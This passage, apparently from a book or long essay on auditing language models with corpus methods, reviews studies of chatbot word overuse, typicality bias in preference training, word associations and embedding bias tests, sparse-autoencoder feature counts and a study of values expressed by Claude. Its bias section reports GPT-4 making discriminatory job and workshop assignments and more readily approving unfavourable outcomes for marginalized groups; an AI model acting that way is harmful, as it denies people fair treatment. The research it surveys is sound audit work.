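Juzek and Ward list several other possible causes, and more than one may contribute. The sample answers used in instruction tuning may contain the words. The network's architecture or an algorithm, such as the one that splits text into tokens, may favour them. ChatGPT may associate them with requests for scientific prose. Settings such as the amount of randomness may affect how often they appear. The people who compare answers for preference training may prefer answers that contain them.

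A journalist had suggested that "delve" comes from the English of the raters, many of whom live in African countries such as Nigeria. Juzek and Ward looked for the words in a corpus of national varieties of English and found that they weren't especially common in any variety. The test is weak because the corpus has only about a million words for most varieties. A word with a true rate of one per million will often appear once or not at all in a sample that size, and a variety with twice the rate would look much the same.

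*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) summarizes a later study by Juzek in which GPT-4.1 overused a verb meaning roughly "emphasize" in 24 of 34 languages. The vocabulary of one English dialect can't directly explain this, though a preference learned in English might carry over into other languages.

To test architecture and algorithms as possible causes, Juzek and Ward used Llama 2, which Meta released both as a base model and as a tuned chat model with the same architecture. They measured each model's average entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more evenly over possible next words. The base model's entropy was about the same on human abstracts (1.616) and ChatGPT's (1.633). The chat model's entropy was lower on ChatGPT's abstracts (0.886) than on human ones (1.051). This points to later training, but any feature of ChatGPT's style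 could have caused the difference. Low entropy also doesn't show that the model gave "delves" a high probability, because a model can put most of its probability on the wrong word.

Juzek and Ward also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. The participants had no significant preference overall, but they tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with chatbots. Juzek and Ward regard the experiment as inconclusive because they had told ChatGPT to add the words, and some fitted badly.

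### Two versions of Llama continue the same abstracts

In their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) directly compared the vocabulary of a base model and a tuned one, Llama 3.2 Base and Llama 3.2 Instruct. They gave both small models the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020, with the same instruction to continue the article. GPT-4o then removed repeated sentences and chat-like comments, which left 2.3 million words from Base and 2.2 million from Instruct.

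"Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in Base's text and 51.4 times per million in Instruct's. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 per million. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and it used 813 of those significantly more often than the human authors did in the real second halves. Comparing the two models therefore identified words that Instruct also overuses by human standards.

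The exact percentages are less reliable. A rate of 0.6 per million in a text of this size is roughly one occurrence. "Nuanced" has clearly become more common, but if Base had used it three times, the reported increase of 8,343 percent would have been about 2,700 percent. The twenty largest increases also include "radar", "flake" and "theanine", a substance found in tea. Juzek and Ward explain that several abstracts in the sample discuss radar and that Instruct repeated the word in its continuations. A measure of dispersion, such as the number of abstracts that contain each word, might have removed such cases.

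### The rating experiment

A rise between Base and Instruct doesn't show that raters wanted the words. To test this, Juzek and Ward needed pairs of texts that differed in how many of the words they contained. They gave each word a score, where B is its rate in Base's text and I its rate in Instruct's:

score = (1/1000) × 100 × (I − B) / B

A word's score is the percentage increase divided by a thousand, and a text's score is the sum of its words' scores. If both models use the other words equally often, "The results underscore a nuanced role for diet" scores 11.1, with 2.8 from "underscore" and 8.3 from "nuanced". "The results show a complex role for diet" would score 0 if both models used all its words equally often.

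Instruct then wrote 500 abstracts for each of 50 keyword lists. Juzek and Ward kept those of about 100 words and dropped any that contained one of the 21 words from their earlier study, because participants might recognize them. The experiment therefore tested the general tendency but not "delve" itself. For each list, they paired the highest-scoring abstract with the lowest-scoring one, then used the 30 pairs with the largest gaps. The average score was 7.2 for the high-scoring abstracts and 1.7 for the low-scoring ones.

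AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used. Nine in ten were from Africa. Juzek and Ward excluded 46.8 percent of the 400, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 ratings. The remaining participants chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4 percent of the time.

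A chi-square test gives p < 0.01 for this result, but it treats all the ratings as independent, even though each pair received about 135 of them. If the word-poor version of one pair happened to describe the results clumsily, everyone who rated that pair would have seen the same clumsy sentence, and the test would count each of their choices as a separate piece of evidence.

Juzek and Ward therefore also fitted a mixed-effects model, which allows for differences between pairs and between people. It gives the same estimate, 0.524, with z = 33.2 and p < 0.001. But this z tests whether the share differs from zero, and people with no preference would choose the word-rich version half the time. The standard error is 0.524 / 33.2, or about 0.0158, so the relevant figure is

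z = (0.524 − 0.5) / 0.0158 ≈ 1.5

When the analysis accounts for the small number of pairs, the p-value is about 0.13 and the 95 percent interval runs from about 49 to 56 percent, so the experiment is compatible with no preference.

Participants also seemed to dislike "nuanced", even though it had the largest increase. They chose the word-rich version only 46.6 percent of the time when it contained "nuanced", and 54.5 percent of the time otherwise. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out, as "delve" had. If people had only recently learned to associate "nuanced" with chatbots, raters at the time of Llama's training may still have liked it, but a later experiment can't determine whether they did.

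The participants, who earned about $15 an hour, also differed from the real raters they stood in for, many of whom work for little pay and under time pressure. Juzek and Ward had argued in their earlier paper that hurried raters may take certain words as a sign of quality because words are quicker to judge than content. If so, excluding inattentive participants removed many of the people most likely to show the effect.

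### Which stage is responsible?

Llama 3.2 Instruct differs from Base in its preference training, but Meta also tuned it to follow instructions, use software tools and avoid unsafe answers. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause, partly because they know of no evidence that the other changes lead to overuse. They suggest repeating the work on models such as OLMo, whose developers release intermediate versions as well as data.

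No one seems to have published a test of the 21 words on such a model, but researchers have since traced similar habits. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) counted the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", which Chinese readers associate with chatbots just as English readers do. The construction became more common with instruction tuning in all five families of open models they examined. It became more common again after preference training in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the two families that had a separate version from that stage. Instruction tuning can therefore contribute to such a habit.

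The preference data support the same conclusion. Answers that raters preferred contained the construction 15 percent more often than rejected ones for Tülu 3, and 26 percent more often for OLMo 2. Peng and colleagues note that all this evidence is observational. Most of the open models also used the construction less often than people do, while five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often. The open models therefore show the direction of the change but don't reproduce the overuse.

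For other habits, the training stage with the most influence varies. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers, such as the name of a tree. When told just to pick a word, they picked "serendipity" 46 percent of the time. In open models with intermediate versions, instruction tuning moved the answers furthest towards those that most models give, and later stages changed little. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) reports a case where preference training had the larger effect. When asked to choose a sauce, an OLMo 3 model picked pesto 5 percent of the time as a base model, 27 percent after instruction tuning and 67 percent after preference training.

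Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, offer a reason for such disagreements. They compared two lines of OLMo 3 models that went through the same sequence of training stages with different data. The line trained on reasoning examples from only two other models lost 62 percent of its variety of meaning during instruction tuning and another 4 points in preference training. The line with more varied sources lost 38 percent and then 23 points. The loss at each stage therefore depends on the data as well as the type of training, so a finding about Llama may not hold for ChatGPT.

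Counting words in the later training data doesn't settle which stage a pattern comes from either. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four models, including OLMo 3, write 20,000 stories, and just over half mentioned a lighthouse. The name "Elias" occurred 2,428 times per million words in these stories, compared with 2.7 in published novels and 4.0 in the fiction in OLMo 3's base training text. Even in the stories in OLMo 3's later training data, the rate was only 52.7.

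Eleven such words, including "Elias" and "lighthouse", appeared in 3 percent of the stories in the instruction-tuning data and 8 percent of those used for preference training. However, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each pair, and "Elias" may appear just as often in the rejected answers.

Peng and colleagues describe the experiment that would show what causes such a habit. To test "delve", researchers would train several copies of one instruction-tuned model on the same preference pairs, but replace "delves into" with "examines" in the pairs for some copies. If only the copies trained on the original pairs came to overuse "delve", the preference data would be the cause.

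### Typicality bias

Raters' preferences might also explain a more general effect. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people favour text that feels familiar and easy to read, a tendency they call typicality bias. They write the reward that a rater implicitly gives answer y to prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how useful the answer really is, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives the answer, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. This probability is a proxy for familiarity. If α is above zero and two answers are equally useful, the one more probable under the base model gets the higher reward.

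Preference training raises the reward while a penalty, with strength β, keeps the model close to where it started. With the base model as the starting point, the ideal result is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose two jokes are equally good, and the base model tells the first 60 percent of the time and the second 40 percent. If α equals β, then γ is 2. Squaring 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.36 and 0.16, so the trained model tells the first joke 0.36/0.52, or 69 percent, of the time. With γ at 10, it would tell the first joke 98 percent of the time, even if raters had only slightly preferred the more familiar joke.

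Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. An answer one standard deviation more predictable than the other had about 1.4 to 1.5 times the odds of being rated more helpful.

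However, two equally correct answers can differ in usefulness. The more predictable answer may also be clearer or better organized, in which case raters would be right to prefer it. Zhang and colleagues also didn't match the pairs on length. Words later in an answer are often easier to predict, so a longer answer may look more typical.

The estimates also can't be put directly into the formula for γ, because Zhang and colleagues measured predictability as an average per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, an estimate of 0.57 becomes an α of only 0.0057. With β at 0.1, a common setting, γ is about 1.06, which would barely change a 60/40 choice. The data support a bias towards predictable answers, but they don't show that it is strong enough to explain most of the lost variety.

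The loss is large. On a measure of how much answers differ in meaning, a Llama base model scored 22.5 percent, and the Tülu version made from it scored 5.3 percent after preference training. When Zhang and colleagues asked the Tülu model for several answers with their probabilities, the score rose to about 15 percent, so much of the range was still available.

### From frequency to standard

A base model produces common phrasings often because they are common in its training text. Typicality bias would also make familiarity part of how answers are judged. If raters reward answers for being familiar, training favors a familiar phrasing over an equally useful unfamiliar one.

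Typicality bias can't fully explain "delve" or "nuanced", because it strengthens what the base model already finds likely, and Llama 3.2 Base hardly ever wrote "nuanced". The OLMo 3 base model chose ketchup 72 percent of the time, so typicality bias should have favoured ketchup over pesto, but after preference training the model chose ketchup 6 percent of the time. Familiarity doesn't explain most of the favourite answers Parikh found either. The models' favourite was the most common word among the answers given for a category in only 14 of 96 categories, and "serendipity" ranked 113th of 122.

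A specific liking for a word could do this even if it were slight. In the standard model of preferences, if raters choose one text over another with probability p, the difference in reward is ln(p / (1 − p)). Training then multiplies the relative probability of the two texts by the exponential of that difference divided by β:

exp(ln(0.524 / 0.476) / 0.1) ≈ 2.6

If the 52.4 percent preference in the rating experiment were real, ideal preference training with β at 0.1 would multiply the likelihood of texts rich in the overused words, relative to the others, by about 2.6. To multiply the use of a word by 84, as happened with "nuanced", raters would have to choose texts containing it about 61 percent of the time. That is a stronger preference than the experiment found, but not an extreme one.

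Reward models offer a more direct way to look for such a preference. Developers train them on raters' comparisons so that they can score new answers automatically. Peng and colleagues gave five reward models answers in which "not X, but Y" was correct but unneeded, along with versions reworded as "Y, not X". Excluding ties, three of the five scored the original higher in 68 to 77 percent of cases. A fourth scored the original higher slightly more often, and the fifth scored the rewording higher more often. These scores are better evidence of a standard than a count of outputs, because developers use them to decide which answers to reinforce.

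### Whose preference the count reveals

An auditor who searched only base training text would have found "delves" and "Elias" to be rare and expected chatbots to use them rarely. Counting words in the models' output immediately shows that they favor these words, and comparing successive versions of a model narrows down the training stage where the preference arose, but neither method identifies the people whose preference it is.

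Juzek and Ward note that raters are often young and live in the Global South, while most published criticism of "delve" comes from the Global North. Almost all the 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so raters may have been ahead of a trend. They may also have favoured the words only because they were skimming unfamiliar text for pay, and might not want those words in their own email.

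The rater may also be a language model. *How Language Models Learn Taste* reports that one judged half of OLMo 3's preference pairs. Such judges have their own stylistic preferences. Peng and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to compare answers containing an unnecessary "not X, but Y" with versions that kept only Y. It tended to prefer the originals, as much as it did when the contrast was needed. According to one answer, Lionel Messi's World Cup title was "not because he finally won" but because of the redemption he had earned over two decades. The judge called a sentence "slightly odd logically" but still preferred it because it "reads smoothly and passionately".

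A model trained on such judgments could acquire the habit without anyone asking for it. To find out whether a chatbot's users share the preference, researchers would have to ask them to judge the same pairs of texts.

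## Word associations: from co-occurrence counts to associations inside models

Juzek and Ward counted single words such as "delve", but auditors often want to know about pairs of words, such as which names are associated with which jobs. Corpus linguists have measured the strength of such associations since 1990, and one common way of training a neural network on text computes almost the same number. This method therefore carries over to models more directly than any other corpus method.

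### Pointwise mutual information

Psychologists once measured word associations by asking people. In one influential study, a few thousand people wrote a one-word response to each of 200 words, and the most common response to "doctor" was "nurse". Psychologists call tables of such responses word association norms, where "norm" means only a typical response.

In 1990, Church and Hanks, in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, proposed estimating these associations from a corpus. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure from information theory:

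PMI(w, c) = log [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))]

Here p(w, c) is the probability that the words w and c occur together, and p(w) p(c) is what that probability would be if they occurred independently. PMI is zero when two words occur together as often as expected by chance, positive when they occur together more often, and negative when less often.

In 15 million words of news from 1987, "doctors" occurs 1,105 times and "nurses" 241 times. "Nurses" follows within a few words of "doctors" 30 times. With logarithms to base 2,

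PMI = log₂ (30 × 15,000,000 / (1,105 × 241)) ≈ 10.7

This is about 1,700 times the chance rate, but that figure is too high because "nurses" could fall in any of four positions after "doctors". Correcting for this subtracts 2 from the score, leaving 8.7, or about 420 times the chance rate.

PMI is unreliable for rare words. If two words each occurred only once in this corpus, side by side, their PMI would be 23.8. Church and Hanks therefore ignored pairs that occurred together five times or fewer.

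Negative scores might reveal prohibitions on combining words. "A" seldom comes just before "doctors", because English grammar requires a singular noun there, and the corrected score for this pair is about −1. Church and Hanks could detect this only because "a" is so common. Two words that each occur ten times per million would appear together by chance only once in ten billion words, so their absence from a small corpus isn't evidence of a prohibition. In the 1.4-trillion-token corpus that Liu and colleagues indexed, they would appear together about 140 times by chance. A count of zero there would be informative, though the reason would still be unknown.

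Church and Hanks also kept track of word order. In 44 million words of news from 1988, "man" came shortly before "woman" 256 times and shortly after it 56 times. "Bread" came before "butter" 15 times and after it once. These counts don't show that some readers would object to always putting men first, whereas "butter and bread" would merely sound odd.

### Word vectors as compressed counts

Word2vec, a program from 2013, learns vectors for words, where a vector is a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. It collects pairs from a corpus, each made up of a word and a nearby word, called its context. For every real pair, it makes k fake ones by drawing contexts at random. Each word has one vector for its use as a word and another for its use as a context. The program adjusts these vectors until the dot product of a pair's two vectors (the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers) is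 high for real pairs and low for fake ones.

In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which values these dot products approach. Suppose a pair occurs R times among the real pairs and F times among the fake ones. The program does best when its odds that the pair is real are R to F, which makes the dot product ln(R/F). Because the fake pairs are random, F is k times the number of meetings that chance predicts. The dot product is therefore

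w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

On the uncorrected count, "doctors" and "nurses" would appear together 0.018 times by chance. With k = 5, there would be about 0.09 fake pairs against 30 real ones, and ln(30/0.09) is about 5.8. This equals the PMI in natural logarithms, 7.4, minus ln 5, which is about 1.6.

These shifted PMI values can be arranged in a table with a row for every word and a column for every context. Word2vec factorizes this table, which means it approximates the table as the product of two much narrower ones. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary had 189,533 words, so the full table would have about 36 billion cells. Two narrow tables of 500-number vectors, one for words and one for contexts, contain only about 190 million numbers. The product can match the full table exactly only if the vectors are long enough. With shorter vectors there are some errors, and training allows larger errors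 for rare pairs than for frequent ones.

Words that appear near the same words tend to get similar vectors, even if they never occur together. "Tulip" and "daffodil" may rarely appear in the same sentence, but both occur near "garden" and "spring".

In a large language model, a word's internal representation also depends on the rest of the text, so no single table of word-pair counts can describe it. Such counts still explain some of its structure. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observed that how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They proved that word vectors learned from such counts should place the months around a circle, and they found this circle in vectors trained on Wikipedia and inside a large language model.

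They then deleted every sentence that mentioned two months, and the circle survived in word vectors of moderate length. They attribute this to the many other words whose use also varies with the time of year. If "snow" occurs near both "January" and "February", it links the two months even if they never appear in the same sentence. A model may therefore associate two words even if an auditor finds no text where they occur together. Similarly, a developer who deleted every sentence stating a stereotype might leave the association in place.

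### The Word Embedding Association Test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) used word vectors to look for human attitudes. The researchers modelled their test on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people sort words by pressing one of two keys. People tend to respond faster when they already associate the words that share a key, as most people do with flowers and pleasant words.

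The Word Embedding Association Test replaces reaction times with the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It needs two sets of target words, such as flowers (X) and insects (Y), and two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant words (A) and unpleasant ones (B). Each target word w gets the score

s(w) = average cos(w, a) − average cos(w, b)

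where a runs over the words in A and b over those in B. If "rose" has an average cosine of 0.30 with the pleasant words and 0.20 with the unpleasant ones, its score is 0.10. The effect size is

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Caliskan and colleagues used ready-made vectors that GloVe, a program similar to word2vec, had produced from 840 billion tokens of web text. For flowers and insects, d was 1.50. Fewer than one in ten million random regroupings of the names would separate them as far. The maximum value of d is 2 because the standard deviation covers both groups, so 1.50 is a wide separation relative to the spread of the scores. However, d would be the same if every score were ten times smaller. It measures how consistently the two groups differ, so even a small difference can produce a large d.

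In another test, male names were closer to career words and female names to family words, with a d of 1.81. The researchers also scored 50 occupations by how much closer each was to words like "woman" than to words like "man". These scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each job in 2015 US employment figures. Jobs with a higher share of women therefore tended to score higher, but the correlation doesn't show whether the vectors reflected the size of the gaps accurately. It would be just as high if web text made every job seem twice as segregated as it is.

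Caliskan and colleagues describe the associations they found as morally neutral for flowers and insects, problematic for race and gender, and accurate for the make-up of occupations. The researchers made these distinctions themselves, since the test uses cosines in every case. They argue that prejudice can be identified only by its harmful consequences.

### Chatbots that pass explicit tests

Companies that sell chatbots seldom let outsiders examine their models' internal vectors, and later training may change how a model uses the associations it learned from text. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore put the test into a prompt. They gave the model two names or group labels and a shuffled list of words, and asked it to write one of the two names or labels beside each word.

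The study started from the observation that GPT-4 looked unbiased on existing tests. For example, when a question about two people didn't contain enough information to answer, GPT-4 responded that there wasn't enough information 98 percent of the time. The new test covered GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, two Claude 3 models and four models based on Llama, all from 2023 or 2024. It used 21 stereotypes from human studies: nine about race, four about gender, three about religion and five about health, which included age and disability.

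In one answer about school subjects, GPT-4 wrote "girl" beside five of the seven humanities and "boy" beside five of the seven sciences. The score adds the share of girls' words that fit the stereotype to the share of boys' words that do, and subtracts 1:

bias = 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43

An even split scores 0 and a perfectly stereotyped one scores 1. In one answer, GPT-4 matched all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black". Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found significant bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. The bias was strongest for race, and larger models tended to show more of it.

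The prompt forces a choice, so a perfect score of 1 need not reflect a strong association. A model can get that score by leaning only slightly towards one answer and always giving it. The prompt also resembles a sorting puzzle, so someone who rejects the stereotype might still sort the words that way because the puzzle seems to call for it.

In the second test, the models made decisions. For example, a model wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. In other versions, it matched a Black and a white candidate with jobs as an executive and a secretary. The models again showed significant bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though the two exceptions were not the same as in the first test. The reported test statistic (t = 36.25 for about 26,500 decisions) implies that they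 disadvantaged the marginalized group about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for even-handed choices. They refused about a fifth of the decisions, most often those about guilt and weapons, but none of the word-matching tasks. The refusals are better evidence of a rule than the word scores, because they show where a model treated the request as unacceptable.

Bias was weaker when GPT-4 considered one person at a time and answered yes or no. It approved of women studying science 91 percent of the time and of women studying humanities every time. The averages for all the stereotypes are less reassuring:

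| Person considered | Yes to a favourable assignment | Yes to an unfavourable assignment |
|---|---|---|
| From a marginalized group | 97% | 85% |
| From the comparison group | 93% | 59% |

GPT-4 almost always agreed to give people something good, whoever they were. But it was much more likely to agree to give something bad to members of marginalized groups than to other people. An auditor who asked only about giving people something good would have missed this difference.

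### Do the associations predict the decisions?

To test whether word associations predict decisions, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 produce both in response to one prompt. The odds of a discriminatory decision were 2.68 times as high for each additional point of association bias. If GPT-4 made the discriminatory choice half the time at a score of 0, it would do so 73 percent of the time at a score of 1.

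However, GPT-4 made the decision with its own word list still in the conversation. Having just written "Julia" beside "wedding", it may have given Julia the wedding workshop to be consistent. The correlation would then come partly from the prompt rather than from an association that also affects decisions without a word list. Bai and colleagues combined the tasks to pair individual answers, as psychologists pair two measurements of the same person. They acknowledge another limitation, that the decisions closely mirror the word lists. A stronger test would run the tasks in separate conversations and check whether the stereotypes with the highest association scores also produce the most biased decisions.

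Bai and colleagues also compared the word-matching scores with a version of the older vector test. GPT-4's vectors are not public, so they used those of other OpenAI models. The correlation was 0.36 for individual prompts and 0.72 when they averaged across the prompts for each stereotype. The vectors are thus a fair guide to which stereotypes are strong in a chatbot's answers, but a poor guide to how it will answer a particular prompt. The vectors also predicted the decisions less well than the word-matching scores did.

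Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can form new social biases through the way they explore their options, rather than from training text. Counting word pairs in the training text could not reveal such biases.

### Counting features instead of words

Word lists work only if the auditor already knows what to look for. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) count features, which are directions inside a model that people can interpret. A model computes thousands of numbers for each token it reads, and these are hard to interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild these numbers from a much larger set of features, using only a few at a time. Because so few are active at once, each feature tends to respond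 to one recognizable thing, such as mentions of dogs or a request for clarification.

Jiang and colleagues used an autoencoder with 65,536 components, trained on Llama 3.3 70B. To compare two collections, they ran Llama on every document and recorded which components became active. For each component, they then subtracted the share of documents in which it was active in one collection from the share in the other. This is a form of keyness that counts texts, as Egbert and Biber recommended, but subtraction favours common components. A rise from 40 to 50 percent ranks above a rise from 0.1 to 5 percent, although the second is a fiftyfold increase.

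They applied the method to answers from Grok-4 and nine other leading models to the same thousand prompts. Grok-4 was 20 percentage points more likely to point out ambiguities and 46 points more likely to invite further interaction. The features come from Llama, which only read the answers, so the counts describe Grok-4's writing, not its internal workings.

For pairs of features, they use a normalized form of PMI:

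NPMI(i, j) = PMI(i, j) / (−log p(i, j))

NPMI has a maximum of 1, which it reaches when two features always occur together. If two features each occur in 20 of 1,000 documents and occur together in 10, their PMI is log₂ 25, or 4.6, and their NPMI is 0.70. The researchers ignore pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet", because those associations are obvious.

A word has a fixed spelling, but someone has to decide what a component means. Jiang and colleagues show a language model ten passages that activate the component and ten that don't, and ask it for a label. They then check the results in several ways:

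- They write new labels for the components that matter most to a comparison, using examples from the texts under study.
- A language model reads the texts and judges whether each supposed property is really there. The figures for Grok-4 come from this check.
- They plant patterns and try to recover them. In one test they added ten artificial texts, including Croatian ones full of emojis, to 990 ordinary ones. The feature counts recovered the planted pairs, while a language model that read the texts directly found them only in some shufflings of the collection.

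Planted patterns are the most convincing check because the researchers know the right answer. The other checks rely on language models. Jiang and colleagues mostly used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to write the labels and to judge them, so an error made in both steps could go unnoticed. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) warns of shortcuts in the data researchers use to evaluate automatic labels.

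A count can be wrong even when the component's label is correct. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) notes that a feature may be split across several components or absorbed into a more specific one. If a "poodle" component activates on text about poodles, the "dog" component may not, and a count of documents about dogs that relies on it will be too low. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) examines a related problem, how reliably a component activates on new texts similar to those that activated it before.

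Some features may also be missing. Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of the autoencoder's 65,536 features, perhaps because Goodfire, the company that made it, had removed many harmful ones. If so, an auditor looking for taboos would be searching after some of the evidence had been removed, as with C4's blocklist.

### A phrase that began as an instruction

The best example in *Interpretable Embeddings* traces a pattern from training text into a model. In 10,000 examples from Tülu 3's instruction-tuning data, features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts co-occurred with a feature for "hope" in the answers. The researchers read the examples and found that many answers to mathematics problems contained "I hope it is correct".

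They then tested Tülu on new prompts and found that it had learned to write the phrase. A chat model that Meta had made from the same base model never wrote it. Tülu was especially likely to use the phrase for problems with several parts and a named character, and sometimes used it for programming problems too. They had used the counts to decide what to test, and the comparison between models is good evidence that Tülu learned the habit from this data.

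In a person's writing, the phrase would suggest a norm of modesty. Here it came from a formatting instruction to the model that generated the training examples. That model was following a rule, but Tülu was trained on the resulting answers, in which the phrase was common, and not on the instruction. The experiment does not show that Tülu would rate an answer lower for leaving the phrase out.

### Facts, stereotypes and standards

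The same uncertainty affects word pairs. "Sorry" probably has a high PMI with both "late" and "loss", but only the apology for being late implies a broken rule. The link between "nurse" and "woman" matches employment figures, but it doesn't show whether writers think nurses ought to be women. Reporting bias may also make the link an inaccurate record of the facts.

Counting features doesn't remove the ambiguity. In 5,000 internet comments, Jiang and colleagues found that features for offensive language occurred together with features for race, gender and religion. A comment that insults a group and one that quotes the insult to condemn it could both raise this co-occurrence count, though their writers hold opposite standards.

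One reply is that the distinction matters little if associations predict decisions. If a model steers a candidate towards a secretary's job, the candidate loses the same opportunity whether the cause is a standard or a statistical habit. Caliskan and colleagues similarly identify prejudice by its consequences. This is a good reason to measure associations as an early warning, but the warning may be false. Studies of both people and language models disagree about how well implicit associations predict behaviour, so an auditor worried about hiring should test hiring decisions directly.

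Biased decisions don't show which standard a model applies either. GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagreed with blunt statements such as "women are bad at managing people", yet it tended to give Ben the management workshop. When Bai and colleagues asked it to check its answers for bias, it mostly found none. It may have had no standard against such assignments, or it may have had one but failed to recognize a violation in any single assignment, since somebody has to lead each workshop. Showing it a tally of a hundred assignments would help distinguish these explanations. If it called the tally unfair, it would have a standard that its individual decisions violate.

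Bai and colleagues don't necessarily want to remove the associations altogether, because a model without them might be unable to recognize a stereotype in someone else's writing. For example, a model that moderates comments must have learned which groups people link with crime before it can flag a joke that depends on the link.

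## Counting the values an assistant expresses in real conversations

An auditor who counts words or grammatical forms still has to work out whether they reflect a norm. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tried to count values, which are already normative. They had a language model read several hundred thousand conversations and list the values that Claude's answers expressed, such as "honesty" or "thoroughness". They define a value as a normative consideration that guides how a model chooses a response.

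### From conversations to values

The work had four steps:

1. The researchers drew a random sample of 700,000 conversations from free and Pro accounts on Claude.ai between 18 and 25 February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took part in 91 percent of them.
2. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated how much subjective judgment each conversation required, on a scale from 1 to 4. "What's the capital of France?" is at level 1, debugging a function at 2, planning two weeks in Italy at 3 and "Should I become a vegetarian?" at 4. The researchers kept levels 3 and 4, which left 308,210 conversations, or 44 percent.
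3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the values in Claude's messages, using one to four words for each. The prompt told it to look for places where Claude endorsed the user's values, introduced others or redirected a request. A separate prompt asked for the user's values, but only those the user stated outright, to protect privacy.
4. A program grouped values with similar embeddings, and a language model named the groups. Repeating this reduced 3,307 distinct values to 266 groups, then 26, then 5. The researchers rewrote unclear names by hand. They had asked for five groups at the top, so that number is not a finding.

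Huang and colleagues illustrated the labels by running their prompts on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. One user wanted shorter product titles for a shop that sells artificial food. The labels for that conversation were "helpfulness", "efficiency", "clarity" and "practical competence". Another user demanded proof that currency trading violates Islamic law, and ChatGPT replied that scholars disagree and suggested that the user ask a scholar. The labels for that conversation included "epistemic humility" and "deference to expertise".

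The table gives Claude's five most common values, followed by the two that users stated most often. The figures are shares of the subjective conversations:

| Value | Expressed by Claude | Stated by users |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% | Not in the top ten |
| Professionalism | 22.9% | 1.5% |
| Transparency | 17.4% | Not in the top ten |
| Clarity | 16.6% | 2.2% |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% | 1.5% |
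| Efficiency | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| Authenticity | 6.0% | 3.8% |

Claude's five most common values account for nearly 24 percent of all the value occurrences on its lists, while three-quarters of the 3,307 values each occur less than 0.04 percent of the time. The two columns are not directly comparable, because the labeller could infer Claude's values from its behaviour but could not do the same for users.

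### How reliable the labels are

Six reviewers checked the labels on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They accepted the lists of Claude's values in 79 of them (98.8 percent). However, they judged existing lists instead of writing their own, and Huang and colleagues did not measure whether the reviewers agreed with one another.

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test of the same extraction prompt in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*. They used a weaker model, from Mistral, to label the values in answers from preference-training datasets. Three annotators saw each answer with four possible values, including the labeller's, and could choose any or none. At least one annotator chose the labeller's value 77 percent of the time. The figure was 99 percent for violence and 97 percent for deception, but only 38 percent for empathy. For 46 percent of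 the examples, the annotators disagreed about whether any value was present.

Arora and colleagues think annotators overlooked empathy because they expect it from every chatbot. Huang's reviewers also struggled to separate ordinary from exceptional helpfulness. This resembles reporting bias, since readers don't mention qualities they take for granted. Claude presumably tried to help in far more than the 23.4 percent of conversations labelled with helpfulness, so that figure may show how often its helpfulness was noticeable enough to label. Counts of conspicuous values, such as deception, are probably more accurate.

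The labeller was also a Claude model, like the models whose answers it labelled. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be inclined to find helpfulness because its training emphasizes helpfulness. They reply that Claude may also be better at recognizing the principles behind Claude's answers, and that the prompts didn't say which assistant had written the answers.

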